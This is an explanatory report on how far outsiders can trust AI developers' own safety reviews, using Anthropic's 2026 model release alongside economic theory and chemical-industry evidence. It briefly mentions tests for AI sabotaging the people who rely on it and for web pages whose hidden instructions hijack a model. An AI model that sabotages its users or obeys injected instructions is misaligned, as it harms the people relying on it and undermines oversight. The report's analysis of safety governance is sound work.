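# Do Regulators and Business Partners Accept AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Reviews?

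## What a developer's safety review is and who outside relies on it

A safety review is a developer's own assessment of whether an AI model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Companies that build advanced models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. They judge the results against rules they wrote themselves and publish what they choose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found, in a survey that drew on experts from more than 30 countries, that most such risk management is still voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

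Outsiders seldom have the means to repeat the tests. A government has to decide whether to make its own rules or rely on the companies' promises instead. A bank that wants to use a model for customer service has to decide how much of the developer's account to believe, and so does an insurer that might cover the bank's losses.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, documents its review process at length. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It has since released two successors, the latest in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The June release is a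 good example of the process because one of the decisions was close.

A developer's safety review starts from its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them, and AI that automates research. Each has a threshold defined in words. For example, a model crosses the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also tests for hacking and restricts it, although it is not one of the four.

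During training, Anthropic saves copies of the model and tests several of them. It includes a "helpful-only" copy, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic reports the results in a system card, the test report a developer publishes with a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, the weapons experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only copy. Anthropic did not directly compare that copy with the finished model, though it expected the two to have broadly similar abilities.

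The weapons tests combined automated tasks with trials with human participants. Experts took the model through every stage of a weapons project and scored how much it helped. In one trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The strongest evidence on new weapons came from a defensive exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three teams without one beat all three teams with one on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

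Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the threshold for known weapons. It decided that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, because it was weak at original ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. Outsiders should be careful with that verdict for two reasons. First, Anthropic had revised the definition of the new-weapons threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. The revision may well have improved the definition, but the company was still judging a close case by a definition it had just changed. Second, the samples are tiny. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for the next model with five biologists, the specialists came out marginally ahead, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1.

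Anthropic's review of automated research asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress and whether the model could replace its research staff. In June it answered no to both, and outside tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, were consistent with those answers. By November the answer was in dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new card, rejected the research verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. Mowshowitz accepted the weapons verdict but asked what test score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

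Anthropic based its safeguards on the verdicts. Fable 5, the public version, runs with classifiers, which are programs that check for requests about biology, chemistry or hacking. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities, for instance by stealing the model. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

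Everyone who makes the decision works for the company. At Anthropic, staff experts write up the findings, colleagues criticise them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "ultimate determination" about how a new model affects the company's risk assessment. For the wider risk reports, published every three to six months, the chief executive and that officer decide together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created as a check on itself. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI has a similar process. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

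The public sees the system card on release day and a risk report some weeks or months later. Anthropic may redact parts of a risk report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. The ratings can also change after publication. The June card rated the risk of the model acting against human interests "very low", though its summary read "low" for the first two weeks until Anthropic corrected it. In August Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

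### Review, promise, audit, legal duty

News coverage and company statements often run together four things that give an outsider very different assurance.

The reviews described so far are internal. A developer can conduct one without anyone outside knowing, and these reviews also cover models that are never sold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses an unreleased model called Model 2 and has a section on the review Anthropic conducts before using a model internally.

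A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no legal penalty backs when the company makes it. Here, the company promises to hold such reviews and act on them. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and can rewrite it with its board's agreement. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

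In an external audit, a body outside the company assesses the developer's claims or practices, regardless of who pays for the work. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, both tested Mythos 5. However, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used the outside results as one input to its own decision. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic found that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 was past that threshold, so neither model could trigger a review under the second condition. Anthropic's own assessment therefore partly determines whether an outside review is required. Anthropic also promises to commission a compliance review about once a year, in which a third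 party checks whether the company followed its own procedures. That reviewer does not judge whether the models were safe.

A legal duty is one that a public authority can enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act both create such duties, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail of the EU act. Anthropic addresses these duties in a compliance framework separate from its voluntary one. OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, and said at the time that its older voluntary framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance and voluntary frameworks overlap considerably, and Anthropic checks each model against the thresholds in both of its frameworks at once. More widely, new laws build the companies' own frameworks into their reporting requirements (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier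 Safety Frameworks*, 2025), so a voluntary commitment can become part of a legal filing.

About twelve companies have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least twelve, more than twice as many as a year earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so by late 2025. In 2026, frameworks grew more in length than in number. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued new or fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, according to the Future of Life Institute.

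The main voluntary commitments began with the White House commitments in July 2023 (the date in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (the date in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were made in Seoul in May 2024. The second version of Anthropic's policy came in October 2024, the second version of OpenAI's in April 2025, and the third version of Anthropic's in February 2026. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed on 29 September 2026.

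### Who reads the reviews, and what they need from them

The outside parties face different decisions, so the same system card can serve one of them well and another hardly at all.

| Party | What it has to decide | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Whether to pass a law, and how strict | Whether the whole industry, careless firms included, tests properly and acts on the results |
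| Regulators | Whether a company has met its duties | Evidence specific enough to hold against the rule, including what the company blacked out |
| Government testers, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What to test, and what to warn their governments about | The developer's methods, and access to the model itself, ideally before release |
| Business customers | Whether to buy, and for which tasks | How the model behaves in their own work, with their own data |
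| Cloud partners | Whether to host and resell the model | How secure it is, and who answers for misuse on their machines |
| Insurers | Whether to cover the risk, and at what price | How often harm happens, and how much it costs |
| Investors | Whether to put in money, and at what valuation | Whether an accident, a lawsuit or a ban could destroy the business |

Anthropic's framework focuses on catastrophes, which makes it useful to lawmakers worried about biological weapons and to government testers, who can compare their own results with the company's. It is much less useful to insurers, who can't calculate a premium from the words "low" and "very low" and have no claims history for a danger that has never materialised. Business customers will find the chapters on everyday reliability more useful. These chapters cover, for example, how often hidden instructions in a web page can hijack the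 model, but the tests use the developer's tasks rather than the customer's.

### Four signs of acceptance

A government or an insurance company can show that it is satisfied with a safety review in four ways. It can say that it approves, rely on the review (act on it without doing its own check), refrain from making rules that it has the power to make, or sign a contract and pay.

A party's actions are better evidence than its statements, because praise commits it to nothing. Still, each of the other three signs can have causes unrelated to the review. A legislature may pass no law because it is deadlocked. A company may buy a model because the rival product is worse, without having opened the system card. Reliance is the most direct of the four signs and the hardest to observe, because a party that skips its own check rarely says so.

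*Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card, records that Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June, three days after the launch, following a US government export-control directive. Whatever the reason for the directive, the published review stayed online but did not keep the model on the market that week. The interruption did not last. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, calls the episode part of the models' "checkered history" while reporting the release of their successors. Business customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests rather than relying on the review before they commented publicly, and Anthropic printed a selection of their comments in its launch announcement.

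## What economic theory says about believing a company's own review

A company that reviews its own product has a reason to pass it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants, used cars and polluting factories in mind. Their models help explain when an outsider should believe a company's account of itself, and why a company might restrain itself before a law forces it to.

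Suppose that careful AI developers test thoroughly and hold back a model that fails, while careless ones skimp on the tests or ignore bad results. Both kinds claim to be careful, and outsiders can't directly see which ones are.

### Signals that careless companies can't afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. In its example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive group *y* and the others only *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

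The less productive applicants will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, or when *y\** is above 1. The more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or when *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. At 1.5, education would raise either group's wage by 1, but it would cost the less productive 1.5 and the more productive only 0.75.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Let *G* be what a developer gains when outsiders believe that it is careful, such as contracts, cheaper capital or lighter rules. A claim separates the two kinds of developer only if

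cost of the claim to a careful developer < *G* < cost of the claim to a careless developer.

If the second half of the inequality fails, careless developers make the claim too and outsiders learn nothing from it.

A published verdict that a model is safe doesn't help readers tell a careful developer from a careless one, because either can write it just as easily, and the careless one saves the money it would have spent on tests. A promise is not much better if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic can rewrite its policy with its board's agreement, because a careless developer can plan to drop the promise once keeping it hurts the business. Letting outside testers in is more informative. Both kinds of developer give up the same staff time, but the careless one also has to expect that the testers will find problems. A binding agreement to pay for any damage works similarly, since a careless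 developer expects to pay more often.

Spence's employers also learn from experience, because they see how productive their hires are and correct their beliefs before hiring again. Customers of AI companies get this kind of feedback about ordinary faults. A bank can find out within weeks whether a model handles its customers' questions as well as the system card suggested. Nobody gets such feedback about biological weapons risks unless something terrible happens, so a mistaken belief about that part of a review can last for years.

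Spence deliberately chose a market in which signallers appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers release models every few months, so a developer that misleads readers in one report risks not being believed in the next. This gives developers a reason to report accurately even when no single report satisfies the inequality, but only on matters that somebody eventually checks.

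Signalling can also be a waste. Suppose that half of Spence's applicants are of each kind. If nobody got any education, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. If employers require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the productive half end up with 1.25 after paying for their education and the other half get 1, so everyone is worse off. Safety testing differs from Spence's education because a test may find a fault worth fixing. But if a developer spends months on paperwork only to look careful, that work, like Spence's education, has no use beyond the signal.

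### How far a pass should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show roughly how much a passed review should raise an outsider's confidence in a developer. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider thinks that 60% of developers are careful. Careful developers pass a safety review 95% of the time, whoever conducts it. Careless developers pass their own review 90% of the time but an independent check only 30% of the time.

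Out of 100 developers, 60 are careful and 57 of those pass. When the other 40 review themselves, 36 pass. The chance that a developer with a pass is careful is therefore

0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 61%.

The outsider started at 60%, so the pass raises their estimate by about one percentage point. An independent check passes only 12 of the 40 careless developers, so the same calculation raises the estimate to 0.57 / 0.69, or about 83%. The table also includes a lenient auditor, perhaps one hoping to be rehired, that passes 60% of careless developers.

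| Who conducts the review | Careless developers that pass | Belief that the developer is careful after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| A lenient auditor | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| An independent checker | 30% | 83% | 10% |

How much a pass should change an outsider's belief depends on the ratio of careful developers' pass rate to careless developers' pass rate. The outsider starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, that the developer is careful. A pass multiplies those odds by 95/90, about 1.06, if the company reviews itself and by 95/30, about 3.2, if an independent body reviews it. Raising careful developers' pass rate from 95% to 100% would hardly help. An outsider can learn much from a pass only if careless developers often fail the review. Once the outsider has the independent result, the company's own pass adds almost nothing. If the two reviews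 make their mistakes independently, it raises the outsider's belief that the developer is careful from 82.6% to 83.4%.

The last column assumes that outsiders hear about every failure, which is unrealistic when the company decides what to publish. Suppose that careful developers publish all their failures and careless ones publish one in four. Then three careful developers and one careless developer report a failure, and a published failure raises the outsider's belief that the developer is careful from 60% to 75%, though it is still bad news about the model. That increase is one reason to give some credit to a company that publishes an unwelcome finding, as Anthropic did in August when it raised its estimate of a risk.

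Developers also publish more than a verdict. A reader can learn from the test results in a system card even when the verdict at the end is worthless, though how much depends on what the company left out.

### What silence gives away

Two economists argued in 1981 that companies may have to publish bad results even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can say nothing, but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The buyer always assumes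 the lowest number that fits the statement, so the seller does best by giving the exact number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a regulated company can withhold facts from its regulator but can't misreport them. The regulator's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the company's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the decision.

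By this argument, an AI developer that published its hacking results but left out its biology results would gain nothing, because readers would assume the biology results were as bad as they could be. In Grossman's model, a law against lying is enough, and governments don't need to force sellers to disclose particular facts, because buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds. This is probably the best theoretical case for letting AI companies decide what to publish, but it depends on conditions that safety reviews often don't meet.

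For a company's claims to be believable, someone has to be able to check them easily. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which a buyer can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify, partly because "best" is so vague. A developer's statement that a risk is "very low" is more like the doctor's claim. Outsiders can repeat a public test on a model that is on sale, but not a weapons trial that used an unreleased copy of the model without its usual refusals.

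Readers also have to notice when something is missing. Milgrom pointed out that his main result in effect assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Anthropic's promise to flag every redaction partly meets this condition, but it doesn't help with a test that the report never mentions.

Silence can have innocent causes too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, considers a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, so a buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all models are safe in some respect and that the test gives a clear answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 models, 40 get a published good result. Of the other 60, 40 clearly fail and 20 have inconclusive results,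 and 10 of those 20 are safe. A reader who sees no result should therefore give the model a one-in-six chance of being safe. If the test always gave a clear answer, the chance would be zero. AI developers have other plausible reasons for silence, such as the risk that details of a weapons test would help someone build a weapon, but a company with a bad result can give the same reasons.

Finally, readers have limited time. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled on average, because he assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but he never learns what the unreported facts were. Most people who read anything about a new model's safety are in much the same position, because they read a summary that the developer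 chose.

Grossman proposed warranties for claims that nobody can verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one $4,000, a full warranty pays $6,000 after a breakdown, so the buyer doesn't need to know the car's quality. If the seller offers less, the buyer can infer that the seller is hiding something.

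An AI developer could similarly agree to pay when its model leaks a customer's data or makes a costly error. But two of the conditions fit AI poorly. In Grossman's basic model, the buyer's behaviour doesn't affect the chance of a breakdown, but how a customer uses an AI model greatly affects the chance that it fails. The seller must also be able to pay. No company could compensate the victims of a man-made pandemic, so a warranty is least informative about the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

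### Acting before the law does

A review can serve a company's interests without persuading anyone that the model is safe, if it makes a law less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled consumers who must spend money and effort to campaign for a law. If companies cut pollution voluntarily, a law would achieve less, and the campaign may no longer be worthwhile. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation rose.

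An invented example shows when this pays. A voluntary step costs a company 10, and a law would cost it 50. Without the step, the chance of the law is 40%, so the company expects to lose 20. With the step, the chance falls to 15% and the expected cost of the law falls to 7.5. The step saves 12.5 and costs 10, which leaves the company 2.5 better off. In general, a step pays when

cost of the step < fall in the chance of the law × cost of the law.

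At these prices, the step is worth taking only if it cuts the chance of the law passing by more than 20 percentage points. A smaller cut is enough if the law would have required the same step, because the company would already have done part of the work.

The public can also gain from this. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 60 and the campaign for it would cost 20, for a net gain of 40. If companies voluntarily deliver benefits worth 45, the law would add only 15, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public has 45 instead of 40, and the companies have avoided the law. But this requires people to know what the companies are delivering. If they believe the companies' promises are worth 45 when they are really worth 15, they still don't campaign, and they end up 25 worse off than with the law. Whether forestalling regulation harms the public therefore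 depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell a good safety review from a bad one.

Each company may also prefer to let the others act. Suppose that five companies would each have to pay 10 for the step and 50 under the law. If each company that joins cuts the chance of the law by 5 percentage points, joining saves it only 2.5, less than the 10 it pays, so every company would rather leave the step to the others. If the chance instead falls by 25 points, but only once all five have joined, a company that expects the others to join saves 12.5 by joining too, and so comes out ahead. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation only when nearly every company in an industry took part. This would give AI companies a good reason to make their promises jointly.

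*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists to the interaction between a company and the government. In its model, the company can regulate itself at any time, the government can impose rules, and an activist group can start a boycott and later end it. Who gains from "private politics", the paper's term for activism and corporate self-regulation, depends on whether a regulator is ready to act.

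| | No active regulator | Active regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies regulate themselves | To prevent or end a boycott | To forestall a law |
| Effect of private politics on companies | They lose | They gain |
| Effect of private politics on activists | They gain | They lose |

The pattern makes sense given what each side would have had without self-regulation. If there is no regulator, companies would have faced no rules, so anything they concede to a boycott is a loss for them and a gain for the activists. When a regulator would have imposed a law, self-regulation lets companies settle for something they prefer, and the activists lose the law. Egorov and Harstad also found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

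*Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018) says that boycotts work best in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch and companies have thin margins. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage tank in the Atlantic, and sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point. Nestlé, which dominated its industry, held out for more than a decade against boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, until regulators in many countries stepped in. AI has features of both cases. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can switch to a rival in minutes, but a company that has built its software around one model can't switch that quickly, and only a few developers make the strongest models.

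All of this assumes that the threat of a law is real. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examined agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest help in return for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated such agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, so there is no threat of a tax for the agreement to pre-empt.

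### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed an alternative to voluntary promises and ordinary regulation in which each company writes its own rules and submits them to the state for approval. Once the state has approved the rules, it can punish the company for breaking them. *Enforced Self-Regulation* described partial versions that already existed in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. Ayres and Braithwaite later revised and expanded the proposal in their book *Responsive Regulation*. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which relies on frameworks that AI companies write themselves, is a more recent partial example.

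Letting AI developers write their own safety frameworks is appealing because they know their models far better than any official does and can revise a framework in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. Enforcement also changes the signalling problem, because a careless company that could otherwise break its promise without penalty would face a fine.

The fine has to be large enough, though. If a company saves 10 by breaking one of its own rules and the regulator catches one violation in five, obeying is cheaper only when the fine is above 50. The regulator's approval of the rules matters just as much, because a company that expects enforcement has an incentive to write rules that it can't break. A regulator that approves a vague framework will later find nothing in it to enforce. The regulator also has to judge a separate set of rules for each company, which takes expertise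 held mostly by the companies themselves.

This gives companies a motive to influence the regulator, and the standard objection to the scheme is that they will succeed. Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. A captured regulator approves weak rules and ignores violations. If it ignores half of the violations it finds, the fine in the example has to rise from 50 to 100 to have the same effect. The public may be worse off than under openly voluntary promises, because official approval makes weak rules look stronger than they are.

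Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which gives citizens' groups power of their own alongside the regulator and the industry, as Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) explains. This makes it harder for the regulator and the industry to strike a quiet deal. *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, models activists who know less than the regulator and can be disruptive, and finds that they can still leave society better off because they discipline captured regulators. AI would be a hard test of that result, because activists can't see a weapons test that a company has redacted the way they can see a polluted river.

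### What the models predict about AI companies

The models rest on different assumptions, so they lead to different expectations about what AI companies and their audiences will do.

| Model | Main assumptions | What to expect from AI companies and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling (Spence) | The claim costs careless companies more than they gain from it | Careful companies volunteer for outside tests and accept liability; well-informed outsiders give little weight to a bare verdict |
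| Disclosure (Grossman; Milgrom) | Companies can't lie, and outsiders notice gaps and assume the worst | Companies publish fully on abilities that anyone can test, and selectively on dangers that only they can test |
| Forestalling regulation (Maxwell and colleagues) | A law is a real threat, and campaigning for it is costly | Promises grow when a law looks likely and shrink when the threat fades |
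| Boycotts and regulation (Egorov and Harstad) | Companies, activists and regulators each respond to what the others may do | Boycotts affect consumer chatbots more than business contracts; where a regulator is active, self-regulation benefits companies at activists' expense |
| Weak agreements (Lyon) | Political opposition blocks stronger measures | Governments accept modest promises because they can't get a law |
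| Enforced self-regulation (Braithwaite) | The regulator is competent and independent | Companies keep rules that the state enforces, but try to write them loosely |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. If a government welcomes a set of promises and passes no law, that fits both Lyon's model and the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which the promises removed the demand for a law. The bill's support before and after the promises is more informative. Forestalling is the likelier explanation if the bill had the votes and lost them after the companies made their promises, but the promises probably changed little if it never had the votes.

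The timing of a framework can also give a misleading impression of why a company issued it. The frameworks that companies issued in 2026 as legal deadlines approached came too late to forestall the laws behind those deadlines, which had already passed. The companies may have been preparing to comply, or they may have hoped to influence how officials would apply the laws and what later laws would require.

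## Experiments and field studies from other industries

Researchers have tested several of these predictions in industries that have had voluntary programmes for longer than AI has. Some measured whether a company's promise reduces demand for a law. Others compared companies' promises with their conduct, or changed how outsiders checked that conduct. In nuclear power and aircraft manufacturing, a government left much of the safety work to the industry, and the results in the two industries were very different.

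### Voluntary programmes and the demand for a law

Malhotra and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that joint promises can forestall regulation, studied voters, activists and government officials, all groups that often call for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists. Participants rated their support for strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, before and after reading about a voluntary programme.

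Malhotra (2019) explained in *Forbes* that the programmes varied in how much recycled plastic companies would use in their containers, either 70% (a "deep" programme) or 30% (a "shallow" one). They also varied in whether every company in the industry or only half would take part.

Participation mattered more than a programme's content. Malhotra described simulations of the political outcome in which supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when companies did nothing. That rate fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted a deep programme and to 16% when it adopted a shallow one. The shallow programme therefore produced about four-fifths of the deep programme's reduction (52 of 64 percentage points) with less than half the recycled plastic.

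These percentages measure how often one side wins, not how far opinions moved. A modest shift can turn a narrow majority into a minority, so the simulations may make the change in opinion look larger than it was.

The finding that nearly every company had to join comes from a 2017 draft by Malhotra and colleagues. In the published version, the effect was strongest when every company joined, so partial programmes may still have a smaller effect.

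Complete participation is easier to achieve in AI than in packaging because only a few companies build the most capable models, but people may still disagree about whether a joint promise covers the industry. Six companies have signed the Joint Commitment, while about twelve have published safety frameworks. By that count, the commitment could seem to cover half the industry, though it could seem to cover nearly all of it to someone who thinks only of the best-known chatbots.

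Participants in the experiments learned the amount of recycled plastic and the share of companies taking part as facts. Someone who reads about an AI company's safety commitment has to guess how well the company will keep it, and no simple figure, like 30% or 70%, describes how much safety it would deliver. A sceptical reader should therefore respond less than the participants did. But the depth of a commitment mattered so much less than participation in the experiments that many people might not notice a weak one.

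### When corporate action builds support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite. They ran two studies of how public support for a law changes when companies announce that they are adopting the practice it would require. Their examples include sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. An announcement might reduce support by leading people to conclude that business is handling the problem, or increase it by alerting them to a problem they hadn't thought of as a matter for the law. Dana and Nadler found that announcements can increase support, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

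The results probably differ largely because the researchers asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing. Such a law costs those companies little, and their example suggests that others can afford it too. In the packaging example, Malhotra and colleagues asked about a ban on plastic packaging, which is far stricter than the companies' voluntary programme of offering recycled plastic. Such a programme could easily make a ban look excessive while making a rule that requires recycled plastic look reasonable.

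The order of the questions may matter too. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation before they mentioned any programme, so participants had already thought about the issue and the programme could do little to draw their attention to it. Hearing the same question twice may also have led some people to change their answer because they assumed the new information was supposed to matter.

Differences in participation could also explain part of the gap. When one well-known company changes its practices, its competitors can carry on as before. This is an argument for a law, but it no longer applies once the whole industry has joined. A better test would keep the voluntary programme the same and vary only the strictness of the proposed law.

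If strictness is the main explanation, voluntary safety frameworks could build support for laws based on companies' own frameworks, like California's, while weakening support for stricter measures, such as a licence to train large models. Polling people only on whether they want AI regulation could miss both effects. Companies that publish a framework would also have a reason to support the milder laws, since these would bind competitors that haven't published one.

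### The chemical industry's promise

Preventing a law does the public little harm if companies' voluntary measures achieve about as much as the law would have. The American chemical industry is an unusually good test of whether they do, because US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government.

King and Lenox used those reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted in October 1989. The industry needed a better reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

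Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

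The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. They treated plants that emitted more than this as dirtier than their peers.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier, larger and better known than their peers. After the programme began, members improved no faster than other companies, and on some measures more slowly. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. This may be because, as King and Lenox suggested, the programme led campaigners and officials to concentrate on companies that hadn't joined.

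The evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. Once the analysis allows for permanent differences between companies, the gap in relative emissions is no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care's members did improve, but the programme doesn't seem to have given them any advantage over other companies.

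King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined for protection. A shared code makes companies look alike from outside, and after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. This protection works only while outsiders can't easily tell how well each company performs. A trade association has limited power to punish its members, partly because competition law restricts the penalties rival companies can impose on one another.

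International bodies approved of the programme despite the findings. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman named Yosie answered the criticism by pointing out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had just formally recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. He also said the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal government report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

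AI safety frameworks share a weakness with the original codes, because each developer sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. They are more specific than Responsible Care was, since they at least identify which dangers would trigger which safeguards. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent, because a serious accident at one would probably lead to demands for rules covering all of them.

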